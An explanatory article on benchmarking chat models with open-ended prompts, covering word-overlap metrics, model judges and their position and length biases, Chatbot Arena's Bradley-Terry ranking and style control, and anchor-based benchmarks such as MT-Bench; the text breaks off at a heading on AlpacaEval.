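# Benchmarks for chat models on open-ended prompts: how to compare many models without reference answers

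## Why open-ended answers cannot be marked against a key

A benchmark for a language model is a set of test prompts and a procedure for scoring the model's answers. Most benchmarks have an answer key that lists the right option or number for each question, and a short program checks the model's answers against it. But many of the requests people make to chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have no single right answer. Requests for a cover letter, a week of dinners or advice about a difficult colleague are open-ended prompts, which many different answers can satisfy well. To test models on such prompts, researchers have people or other language models judge the answers, and then rank the models by those judgements. Developers cite these rankings widely, but how far to trust them is disputed.

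Suppose a user wants a two-sentence message asking a neighbour to play less music at night. One good answer is "Hi Sam, could you turn the music down after ten? The baby wakes up." Another is "Dear neighbour, our bedroom shares a wall with your living room, and we hear every song. Would you mind using headphones late in the evening?" The first suits a neighbour the sender knows and the second perhaps a stranger, but nothing in the request makes either one the correct answer.

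Suppose a test-maker still uses the note to Sam as the reference answer, the fixed text that a program compares every other answer with. Under exact matching, the headphones note scores zero, and so does every other note, even a copy of the reference with "Hello" in place of "Hi". Exact matching works for answers like "Paris" or "42", but for very little writing.

### Counting shared words

Older measures give an answer partial credit for the words it shares with a reference. For each length from one to four words, BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates the fraction of the answer's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the score if the answer is too short. The simplest of the ROUGE measures, which come from automatic summarisation, is ROUGE-1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the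 total number of words in the two texts. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the note to Sam has 14 words and the headphones note has 25. They share two, "you" and "the", so ROUGE-1 is 4/39, or about 0.10. They share no run of two words, so BLEU in its plain form is zero. Changing one word of the reference gives "Hi Sam, could you turn the music up after ten? The baby wakes up." This asks for the opposite of what the sender wants, but it scores 0.93 on ROUGE-1 and about 0.78 on BLEU.

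That example is contrived, and both measures do track human opinion reasonably well in translation and summarisation, where a good output has to reuse much of the reference's vocabulary. A good reply in conversation need not. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The recorded human reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. The model's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is zero.

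They also tested whether the scores agree with people's judgments. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department graded replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the conversation. They graded five candidate replies to each of 20 Twitter exchanges and 20 technical-help exchanges about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best overlap measure, a version of BLEU that counts runs of at most two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human grades (1 would be perfect agreement in order, 0 none). ROUGE had a correlation of 0.12. On the Ubuntu exchanges, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero. But when the researchers split the volunteers at random into two halves, the halves' grades correlated at about 0.95. That figure overstates how closely individual volunteers agreed, because each half averages the grades of about a dozen people and the researchers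 had dropped two raters who disagreed with the rest. Even so, the volunteers clearly saw a difference between good and bad replies that the overlap measures did not capture.

Adding more references helps somewhat. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) added four human-written replies to the original one for each conversation. The correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.22 on one measure of correlation and from 0.14 to 0.28 on another, but it remained weak. Liu and colleagues had expected this because conversation allows so many good replies that matching them would take an impractical number of references. For story writing, using a reference may even make automatic scoring less reliable. In *OpenMEVA* (2021), a test of automatic measures on generated stories, measures that ignored the reference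 were more competitive than those that used one, though even the best agreed only weakly with human readers.

The practice continues. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) marks an open-ended reply as correct if its ROUGE-1 score against the closest human reference is at least 0.27. It also warns that word overlap may not reflect meaning or the quality of an argument. If the note to Sam were the only reference, the headphones note would fail at that threshold and the request for louder music would pass.

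A key built from the answers models usually give would also penalize originality. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell mostly into two groups: time as a river and, less often, time as a weaver. If the river were the key, most models would match it, and an answer with a fresh image would lose marks even though it was closer to what the person asking wanted.

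### What people use chat models for

This matters because open-ended requests are a large part of use. That is partly a result of how developers train chat models. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining), then learns to produce good responses to requests (post-training). Here, an aligned chat model is one that has been through post-training and so follows instructions and suits its users.

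*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of that second stage at OpenAI. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of several models. The team trained another model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that this predictor scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. By "aligned", the team meant that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values at large.

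The same team sorted customers' requests by type. Generating text made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, while answering questions from a supplied text made up 2.6% and classification 3.5%. Standard academic test sets lean heavily towards the last two types because they are easy to mark. This mismatch hurt models trained on academic tasks. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of such tasks instead of on human preferences, the resulting models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons against a baseline trained on the contractors' demonstrations, while the model trained on preferences won 73%.

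In a later study of far more people, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a model classify about 1.1 million messages. By mid-2025, practical guidance accounted for roughly 29% of use, writing for 24% and seeking information for 24%. In their example, a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, because the answer is the same for everyone who asks, while one who asks for a training plan is seeking guidance, because the plan has to fit the runner's goals and current fitness. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three categories still lead among more than a billion users.

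Jiang and colleagues tried to count open-ended requests directly. They took short, harmless English prompts from a public collection of conversations and had a model sort them by whether they allowed one valid answer or several. This gave 26,070 open-ended prompts and 8,817 closed ones, a ratio of about three to one. Because the prompts were heavily filtered, this ratio can't be taken as an estimate for all chat. Categories such as "writing" also aren't wholly open. In about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask for changes to a text they have supplied, and a translation or summary is more constrained than a poem. Even so, a test made only of questions with fixed answers would leave out most of what the three studies describe.

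A test marked against a key can also miss the effect of alignment. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared LLaMA, a family of models with pretraining only, with Vicuna, their chat version of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, LLaMA-7B scored 35.2 and a Vicuna-7B trained on about 3,000 selected conversations scored 37.3. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, most of them open-ended, GPT-4 graded the two models 2.74 and 5.95 out of 10. LLaMA-13B scored nearly ten points higher than this Vicuna on MMLU, but GPT-4 gave it only 2.61 on MT-Bench. When asked for three ways in which central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B discussed interest rates, inflation and employment.

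A knowledge test can also detect a difference that an open-ended test misses. A Vicuna-7B trained on far more conversations scored 47.1 on MMLU, ten points above the one trained on the small selection, but its MT-Bench grade hardly changed (6.00). Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of test, which seems right, since it is a waste to ignore a key where one exists. They also found that a reference answer helped GPT-4 judge mathematics. In 20 trials with wrong answers to mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted the wrong answer 14 times. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to three.

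### Four choices in place of a key

A benchmark without a key needs more parts, and the choice of each can change the result. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists four: the prompts, the judge, the form of the judgement, and the rule that combines many judgements into one ranking.

Prompts may come from a fixed list or arrive live from users. A fixed list lets anyone repeat the test and gives every model the same questions, but it becomes less reliable over time because the questions can end up in the training data of later models. Live prompts stay fresh and resemble real use more closely, but two models may get rather different questions.

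The judge may be a person or a model judge, a language model that compares or grades the answers of other models. People are the natural authority on what people like, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree. Jiang and colleagues showed each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts to 25 people, who often split over which answer was better. On some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. A single verdict on such a pair depends as much on the judge's taste as on the answers, and benchmark designers can only hope that tastes average out over many prompts and judges.

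In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and decides which is better, or calls a tie. In absolute (or pointwise) scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise judging for their public voting site because they saw no way to make thousands of strangers apply a common grading standard. Visitors can say which of two answers they prefer, even though they may give the same answer different grades.

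Comparing answers in pairs introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had one model answer each question twice and asked a model judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When the verdict changed with the order, the judges mostly favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, with answers that even people sometimes could not tell apart, and those judges date from 2023. The usual precaution is to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and record a tie otherwise.

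Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements, and pairwise comparison already needs many. Suppose 20 models answer 500 prompts. Absolute scoring takes 20 × 500 = 10,000 judgements, while comparing every model with every other in both orders takes 20 × 19 × 500 = 190,000. Many benchmarks therefore pick one model as the anchor (or baseline) and compare the others only with it, which in this example takes 19 × 2 × 500 = 19,000 judgements. This assumes that a model's performance against the anchor is a fair guide to its performance against the rest.

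The last choice is how to combine the judgments into a score for each model. Benchmarks usually average grades. For pairwise comparisons, the simplest score is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counted as half a win. A model with 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 60%. If all models have faced the same opponents on the same prompts, win rates alone are enough to rank them.

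Researchers usually check a ranking by comparing it with one they trust more, and a common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a correction). Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. For example, if one ranking of four models is A, B, C, D and the other is A, B, D, C, five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau measures only agreement, so two rankings that share a mistake can still score 1.

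### The Bradley-Terry formula

Win rates stop being comparable once models face different opponents. A model that has met only weak rivals will have a high win rate whether or not it deserves one. The standard answer is a formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who gave each competitor a single number for strength and made the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

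P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θj − θi))

Here θi is the strength of model i, its Bradley-Terry score. If i and j are equally strong, the probability that i wins is one half. As θi increases relative to θj, exp(θj − θi) approaches zero and the probability approaches 1. The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j is θi − θj. We can therefore add the difference between i and j to the difference between j and k to get the difference between i and k, or multiply the corresponding odds to get the odds that i beats k.

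Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, B beats model C 70% of the time, and A and C have never been compared directly.

| Pair | Chance of winning | Odds | Difference in θ | Gap on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (observed) | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 70 |
| B over C (observed) | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 147 |
| A over C (predicted) | 78% | 3.5 | 1.25 | 218 |

The odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 78%. The formula gives this figure from the results for A against B and B against C, even though no judge has compared A with C. This allows a leaderboard to rank a hundred models when most pairs have rarely or never been compared.

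The final column converts θ to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying it by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10, which amounts to multiplying by about 174. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. A gap of 70 points, which can look large on a leaderboard, means that the higher model wins six comparisons in ten. The Elo scale is different from the Elo procedure, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Gao and colleagues did not use the procedure in their study because its rankings depend on the order in which results arrive. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula finds the strengths that make all the results together most probable, so the order of the results has no effect. Chiang and colleagues switched their own site from the Elo procedure to Bradley-Terry for statistical reasons.

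The 78% is a prediction, and it may be wrong. Suppose that judges then compare A with C, and A wins only 45% of the time. Now A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Preferences that form a loop like this are called non-transitive, and they can arise if, say, C is strong on exactly the qualities that A lacks. No set of three scores, one per model, can reproduce these results, but the fitting procedure will still return three scores. If each pair has met equally often, B ranks first because its average win rate is 55% against 52.5% for A, even though A wins their direct comparisons. It is an empirical question whether such loops are common among real models or are rare and average out over many prompts.

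A second limit, which holds even when the formula fits perfectly, is that the scores don't show whether any of the models is good. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 1,000 to every score would not change any prediction. Chiang and colleagues therefore have to fix one model's strength at an arbitrary zero before they can calculate the others. The 60% and 70% in the table could come from three models that all give bad legal advice but differ in politeness, or from three excellent models. Visitors to the voting site can press a button marked "both are bad", which records something about the quality of the answers, but the formula has no term for it.

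Absolute scoring is meant to measure how good a model's answers are, regardless of which other models are tested, so an average of 8 out of 10 is supposed to mean that the answers were good. But Zheng and colleagues expected grades to shift more than comparisons do when one model judge replaces another, and a judge that grades answers one at a time may also miss a small difference that would be obvious side by side. One response is to give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached, so that a grade at least has a stated meaning.

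### Three approaches and what divides them

The three main ways of comparing chat models on open-ended prompts combine these choices differently. Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects live votes from people who see answers from two unnamed models, and ranks the models by Bradley-Terry score. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use a fixed list of prompts and have a judge model compare each model's answers with those of one anchor model. Other benchmarks have the judge score each answer on its own, increasingly with a rubric.

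Their defenders disagree on four points:

- whether judges are more reliable when they compare two answers or when they score one;
- whether results against a single anchor can put all the other models in the right order;
- whether a ranking stays fair while developers add models, tune them to the test and withdraw them;
- whether a model that ranks higher gives better answers, or only answers that judges like more.

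## The case for live votes between anonymous models

Arena opened in spring 2023 as a free website where anyone could send a request to two chat models and vote for the better answer. Chiang and colleagues, who built it, sort benchmarks by whether the prompts are fixed or live and whether the score comes from an answer key or human preference. In early 2024 most benchmarks used fixed prompts and an answer key. Arena's builders chose live prompts and human preference because they wanted to test models on open-ended requests that had not appeared in their training data.

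Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, and free access to good models gives them a reason to bring real work. One advantage is that the judge is usually the person who made the request. Someone who wants a note to a neighbour knows the neighbour and can tell whether the tone is right, while a hired rater or a model judge lacks that context. Live prompts can also stay useful as models improve. Once every model handles a fixed list of prompts well, the list no longer separates them and somebody has to write a new one. On Arena, visitors who now get good answers to easy questions can ask harder ones.

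By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with only about 1% of the prompts. The team took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had a model judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. The gap between two models therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and on Arena visitors choose the prompts. The site also ranks models separately on harder prompts. In November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), about a third of all prompts counted as hard and 5.5% as expert-level.

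### What happens in one comparison

After a visitor enters a prompt, the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. A visitor who can't decide yet may continue the conversation with both. The visitor can vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and then draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not count towards the ranking. Votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the two models do not count either.

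Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a company they like. A reply can still mention the model's maker, so the builders filter out conversations that contain such names. They also look for careless voters by comparing each user's votes with those of earlier voters on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues tested this method on 25 ordinary users and 25 users they had picked by hand for junk input, such as typing "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the junk users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

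A more serious worry is that ordinary visitors may judge poorly. The team sampled 160 battles (Arena's word for these comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes over each battle. Visitors agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other.

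The agreement is decent, but visitors were more lenient toward the weaker models. Against Llama-2-13b, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the visitors' votes and 87% to 89% of the students'. The builders attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If visitors overlook errors equally often in every model's answers, the gaps between scores shrink but the order stays the same. A model whose errors are unusually convincing would move up the ranking.

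The site asks voters to compare answers because strangers are unlikely to share a grading standard. Later evidence suggests that even one person's standard changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the average share was 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

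But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A leaderboard built on absolute verdicts would have shown these models getting worse, although they had not changed. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, difficulty and broad content of the prompts. Their data did not include the text of the prompts, so they can't rule out subtler changes in what people asked. Even so, the result supports asking visitors which answer is better rather than how good each one is.

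### Why the fit replaced running Elo updates

Arena began with the Elo procedure from chess, which can handle many models and rate a new one after fairly few votes. After each vote, the procedure changes a model's rating by

K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings, and K scales each rating change.

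Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins five of ten votes. If A wins the first five and B the last five, A finishes about 50 points behind B. If the order is reversed, A finishes about 50 points ahead. The early winner is the favourite by the sixth vote, so its five losses take away more points than its five wins added. A smaller K reduces the swing, but a new model's rating then takes longer to reach its proper level.

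In chess this is useful, because players improve and decline, and recent games are a better guide to their present strength. A fixed version of a language model does not change, so recent votes are no better a guide to its strength than older ones. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration from the site in which running the same votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, Chiang and colleagues announced the move to the Bradley-Terry fit, which gives A and B in the example above equal scores whichever of them wins first.

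The fit chooses the scores with the smallest total penalty over all votes. The penalty for each vote is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the scores imply for the actual outcome. If the scores imply a 70% chance that A wins, the penalty is 0.36 when A wins and 1.20 when B wins.

Arena first divides each penalty by the probability that the site drew that pair, so that all pairs count equally. Otherwise, a pair shown ten times as often would have ten times the influence. This would hardly matter if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, but when preferences form loops, the best-fitting scores depend on how much each pair counts.

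The fit also gives each score a confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases. Chiang and colleagues compared two ways to calculate it. The bootstrap draws many random samples from the votes and refits the scores each time. The "sandwich" method uses a formula based on how far the votes depart from the fit's predictions. They chose the sandwich method because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. It also stays valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is only approximately true. Anyone can check the calculation on released votes with *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboards.

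These intervals cover only random variation in which votes came in. A score of 1500 ± 5 precisely estimates what Arena's visitors prefer, but other people might well prefer something else.

### How a new model gets a score

A new model can be rated without facing every model on the leaderboard. Suppose it wins 45% of 500 votes against a model rated 1500 and 61% of another 500 against a model rated 1400, for a total of 530 wins in 1,000 votes. With the two opponents' scores held fixed, the new model's score is the one at which the formula predicts 530 wins, which is about 1471.

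The estimate is still rough. With 1,000 votes, the 95% interval extends about 22 points either way, even if the opponents' scores are exact. Halving the width takes about four times as many votes, so it matters which pairs the site shows. The 2024 paper proposes drawing each pair with a probability proportional to

√(σ²/n) − √(σ²/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and σ² is the estimated variance of its results. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's estimated win rate, and the second is what it would be after one more vote. The site therefore favours pairs for which another vote would reduce this error most. If two pairs have equal variance and one has 100 votes while the other has 1,000, the site shows the first about 31 times as often.

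Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, random drawing needed 6,800 votes, 54% more than the rule's 4,400. For the Bradley-Terry scores, which the leaderboard shows, random drawing needed 17,200 votes, only 5% more than the rule's 16,400. The rule helps, but most of the reduction in votes comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, which can score a model from its votes against a few opponents instead of every model on the board.

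The site's published policies are simpler than this rule. Under an earlier policy, LMArena gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after that, with a weight of 3 for models in the top ten. The higher weight helps new models collect votes sooner. In early 2024, the site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day for about 50 models. At 1,500 votes a day, a new model would need about 17 days to collect 1,000 votes if all models had equal weights, but less than four days if it had five times the weight of the others.

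Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena gives public models roughly equal chances of being chosen for a battle, but chooses new and leading models more often. It lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. Developers may also test unreleased models privately, though people disagree about whether this is fair.

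### Holding style equal

Visitors may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings, even if its content is no better. By August 2024 some rankings looked odd enough that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then running the site, opened by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The group's answer was style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

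P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z measures how the two answers differ on one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. For length, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* divides the difference between the two token counts by their sum. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Each γ measures how strongly its feature affects votes, and the fit estimates it together with the models' scores.

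Suppose A beats B 56% of the time. Without style control, this puts A ahead by 0.24 in θ, or 42 points on the Elo scale. Suppose also that A's answers always have 600 tokens and B's 400, so that z for length is 200/1,000 = 0.2, and that γ for length is 0.9 across the whole site. Length then accounts for 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of A's lead. The remaining 0.06 equals about 11 Elo points, which gives A a 51.5% chance of winning at equal length.

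Votes between A and B alone could not show this, because A's answers are always longer by the same proportion. The fit estimates γ from battles where the length difference varies. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ is positive. The leaderboard then ranks models by θ alone, as if every pair of answers had the same length and formatting.

This correction changed the 2024 ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. But the correction may remove too much. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may be better for that reason, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate length from quality. Li and colleagues admit this and propose randomised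 trials.

Arena has since used the same technique for other influences on votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues apply it to emoji and emotional tone. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. They favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the visitor had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

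### The leaderboard in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on its text board. The top ten for the week of 23 to 29 November appear in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
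| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

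The first- and tenth-ranked models are 26 points apart, so the first would win about 54% of comparisons between them. In early September, IT之家 reported 1507 for first place and 1492 for tenth, a gap of only 15 points, which amounts to a 52% win rate. Anyone choosing between two of these models for everyday use would hardly notice such a difference.

Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank to show how uncertain the position is. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. In the table, Gemini 4 Carbon could be anywhere from first to fourth, and Claude Opus 4.7 could be as high as fourth. Arena treats two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. On these rounded figures, the first and tenth models are tied,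 even though their intervals are 12 points apart.

Early scores have held up reasonably well. Claude Fable 5.1 entered in September at 1504 ± 11 with 2,906 votes, and by late November it was at 1502 ± 5 with nearly eight times as many. Gemini 3.8 Flash entered the same week at 1494 ± 9 and was later at 1498. Neither score moved outside its first interval, though this is a weak test because the later scores presumably include the earlier votes. The board also keeps old models on the same scale as new ones, and still lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4, in 307th place.

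### What the defenders admit

Votes come in slowly, and dividing them by language or subject leaves few for each model. The French board of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 51,497 votes on 176 models. In December 2025 its top model had 377 votes and an interval of ±33, so its rank could have been anything from 1 to 23. Including votes from converted chats makes the total grow faster, but it also changes what the board measures, because those chats contain longer and harder requests and more coding.

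The voters are self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. They warned that the prompts might not resemble use at work or in specialised fields. In their data, 77% of conversations were in English. By November 2026, Arena had classified 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total, under software and IT services, whereas programming is not among the three leading uses of ChatGPT. Style control can't correct for this because it adjusts for how the answers look, not for who votes. Chiang and colleagues also note that their votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

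Nobody can repeat the test exactly. Any two models on the leaderboard have mostly answered different prompts from different people, and a developer can't put a new model through the same battles as its rivals. Arena has released part of its data, a total of 1.5 million prompts by April 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Researchers can send those prompts to a new model, but they need someone else to judge the answers, because the visitors who wrote the prompts are no longer there to vote.

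## The case for fixed prompts, one fixed opponent and a model judge

Collecting enough votes to rank a new model on Arena can take days, which is too slow for a developer choosing between ten versions of a model still in training. Benchmarks with a model judge are quicker. They fix the prompts, the judge and usually the opponent, so that only the tested model changes between runs. If one version scores higher than another, the developer can at least rule out easier prompts or more lenient voters as the reason.

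Defenders of this setup make a mostly practical case. In 2024, running one of these benchmarks cost between $10 and $25 per model. Runs are also fast, because the judge can work on many prompts at once. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, made 17,000 calls to a judge in one day, enough for 17 complete evaluations on 500 prompts. Anyone with the prompts can repeat the evaluation, and the judge can write out reasons for each verdict. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat Arena as the standard to approximate but consider live human votes too expensive to use while developing a model. The approximation is useful only if a model judge picks roughly the answers people would.

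### GPT-4 and 58 human judges

Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with MT-Bench. They wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics, coding and the humanities. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered every question, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

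The researchers tried three ways of using a model judge: pairwise comparison, grading single answers from 1 to 10, and judging with a worked solution as a reference. They converted the grades into pairwise verdicts to compare them with human votes.

The best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure leaves out ties. It also leaves out the cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, because the researchers counted those as ties. On the first question of each pair, the figures for pairwise comparison were:

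| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human judge | 85% | 66% |
| Two human judges | 81% | 63% |
| A human judge and the human majority | 90% | 81% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 50% | 33% |

The figures with ties come from 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and a human vote. Those without ties come from the 859 in which both picked a winner, and the two agreed on about 730 of these. In the other 484, at least one of them called a tie, and they agreed only about a third of the time. So when both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one, but they often disagreed on whether either answer was better.

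GPT-4 agreed with people more often (85%) than people agreed with each other (81%), but that doesn't make it a better judge than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues treat the majority's agreement with individuals as the upper limit for any judge. GPT-4 came close to that limit when ties were excluded (85% against 90%) but fell well short when they were included (66% against 81%).

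Agreement also depended on the gap in strength between the two models, rising from about 70% for similar models to almost 100% for very unequal ones. A judge like this can sort strong models from weak ones, but developers mostly want to compare versions that are nearly equal.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasons. People called the reasons reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of those willing to change had probably missed something, but others may have given way to a fluent argument. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

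In the position-bias test described earlier, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 86% of mathematics and coding questions, but on only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. It was therefore less consistent on the kind of open-ended prompts the method is meant for. The bias almost vanished when the models were very unequal. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 98.8% of the time.

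To test for a bias towards long answers, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and pasted the reworded list above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

### What one opponent saves

The saving from an anchor, already large in the earlier example with 20 models, grows with the number of models. With n prompts and m models, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of models, so a full comparison takes

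n × m(m − 1)/2

judgements. Comparing each model with one anchor takes about n × m. For 500 prompts and 100 models, that is 2,475,000 judgements against 50,000. Showing each pair in both orders doubles both figures, to 4,950,000 and 100,000.

Arena-Hard, a benchmark described below, needed 1,000 judgements per model and cost about $20 in 2024, or two cents a judgement. At that price, comparing 100 models would cost $2,000 with an anchor and $99,000 if every pair were compared. The difference matters most when a new model arrives, because with an anchor the cost of adding it doesn't depend on how many models are already on the leaderboard. A 101st model would need 1,000 judgements against the anchor, for $20, but 100,000 against the other 100 models, for $2,000.

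Human judges would cost far more than a model judge. Zheng and colleagues paid $20 for judging 20 questions, so at their rate a single human judgment on each of 500 prompts would cost $500. With a fixed opponent, adding a new model doesn't change the existing results, because each model's win rate is independent of which other models are tested. However, the tested models are never compared directly with each other.

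### AlpacaEval and answers of equal length

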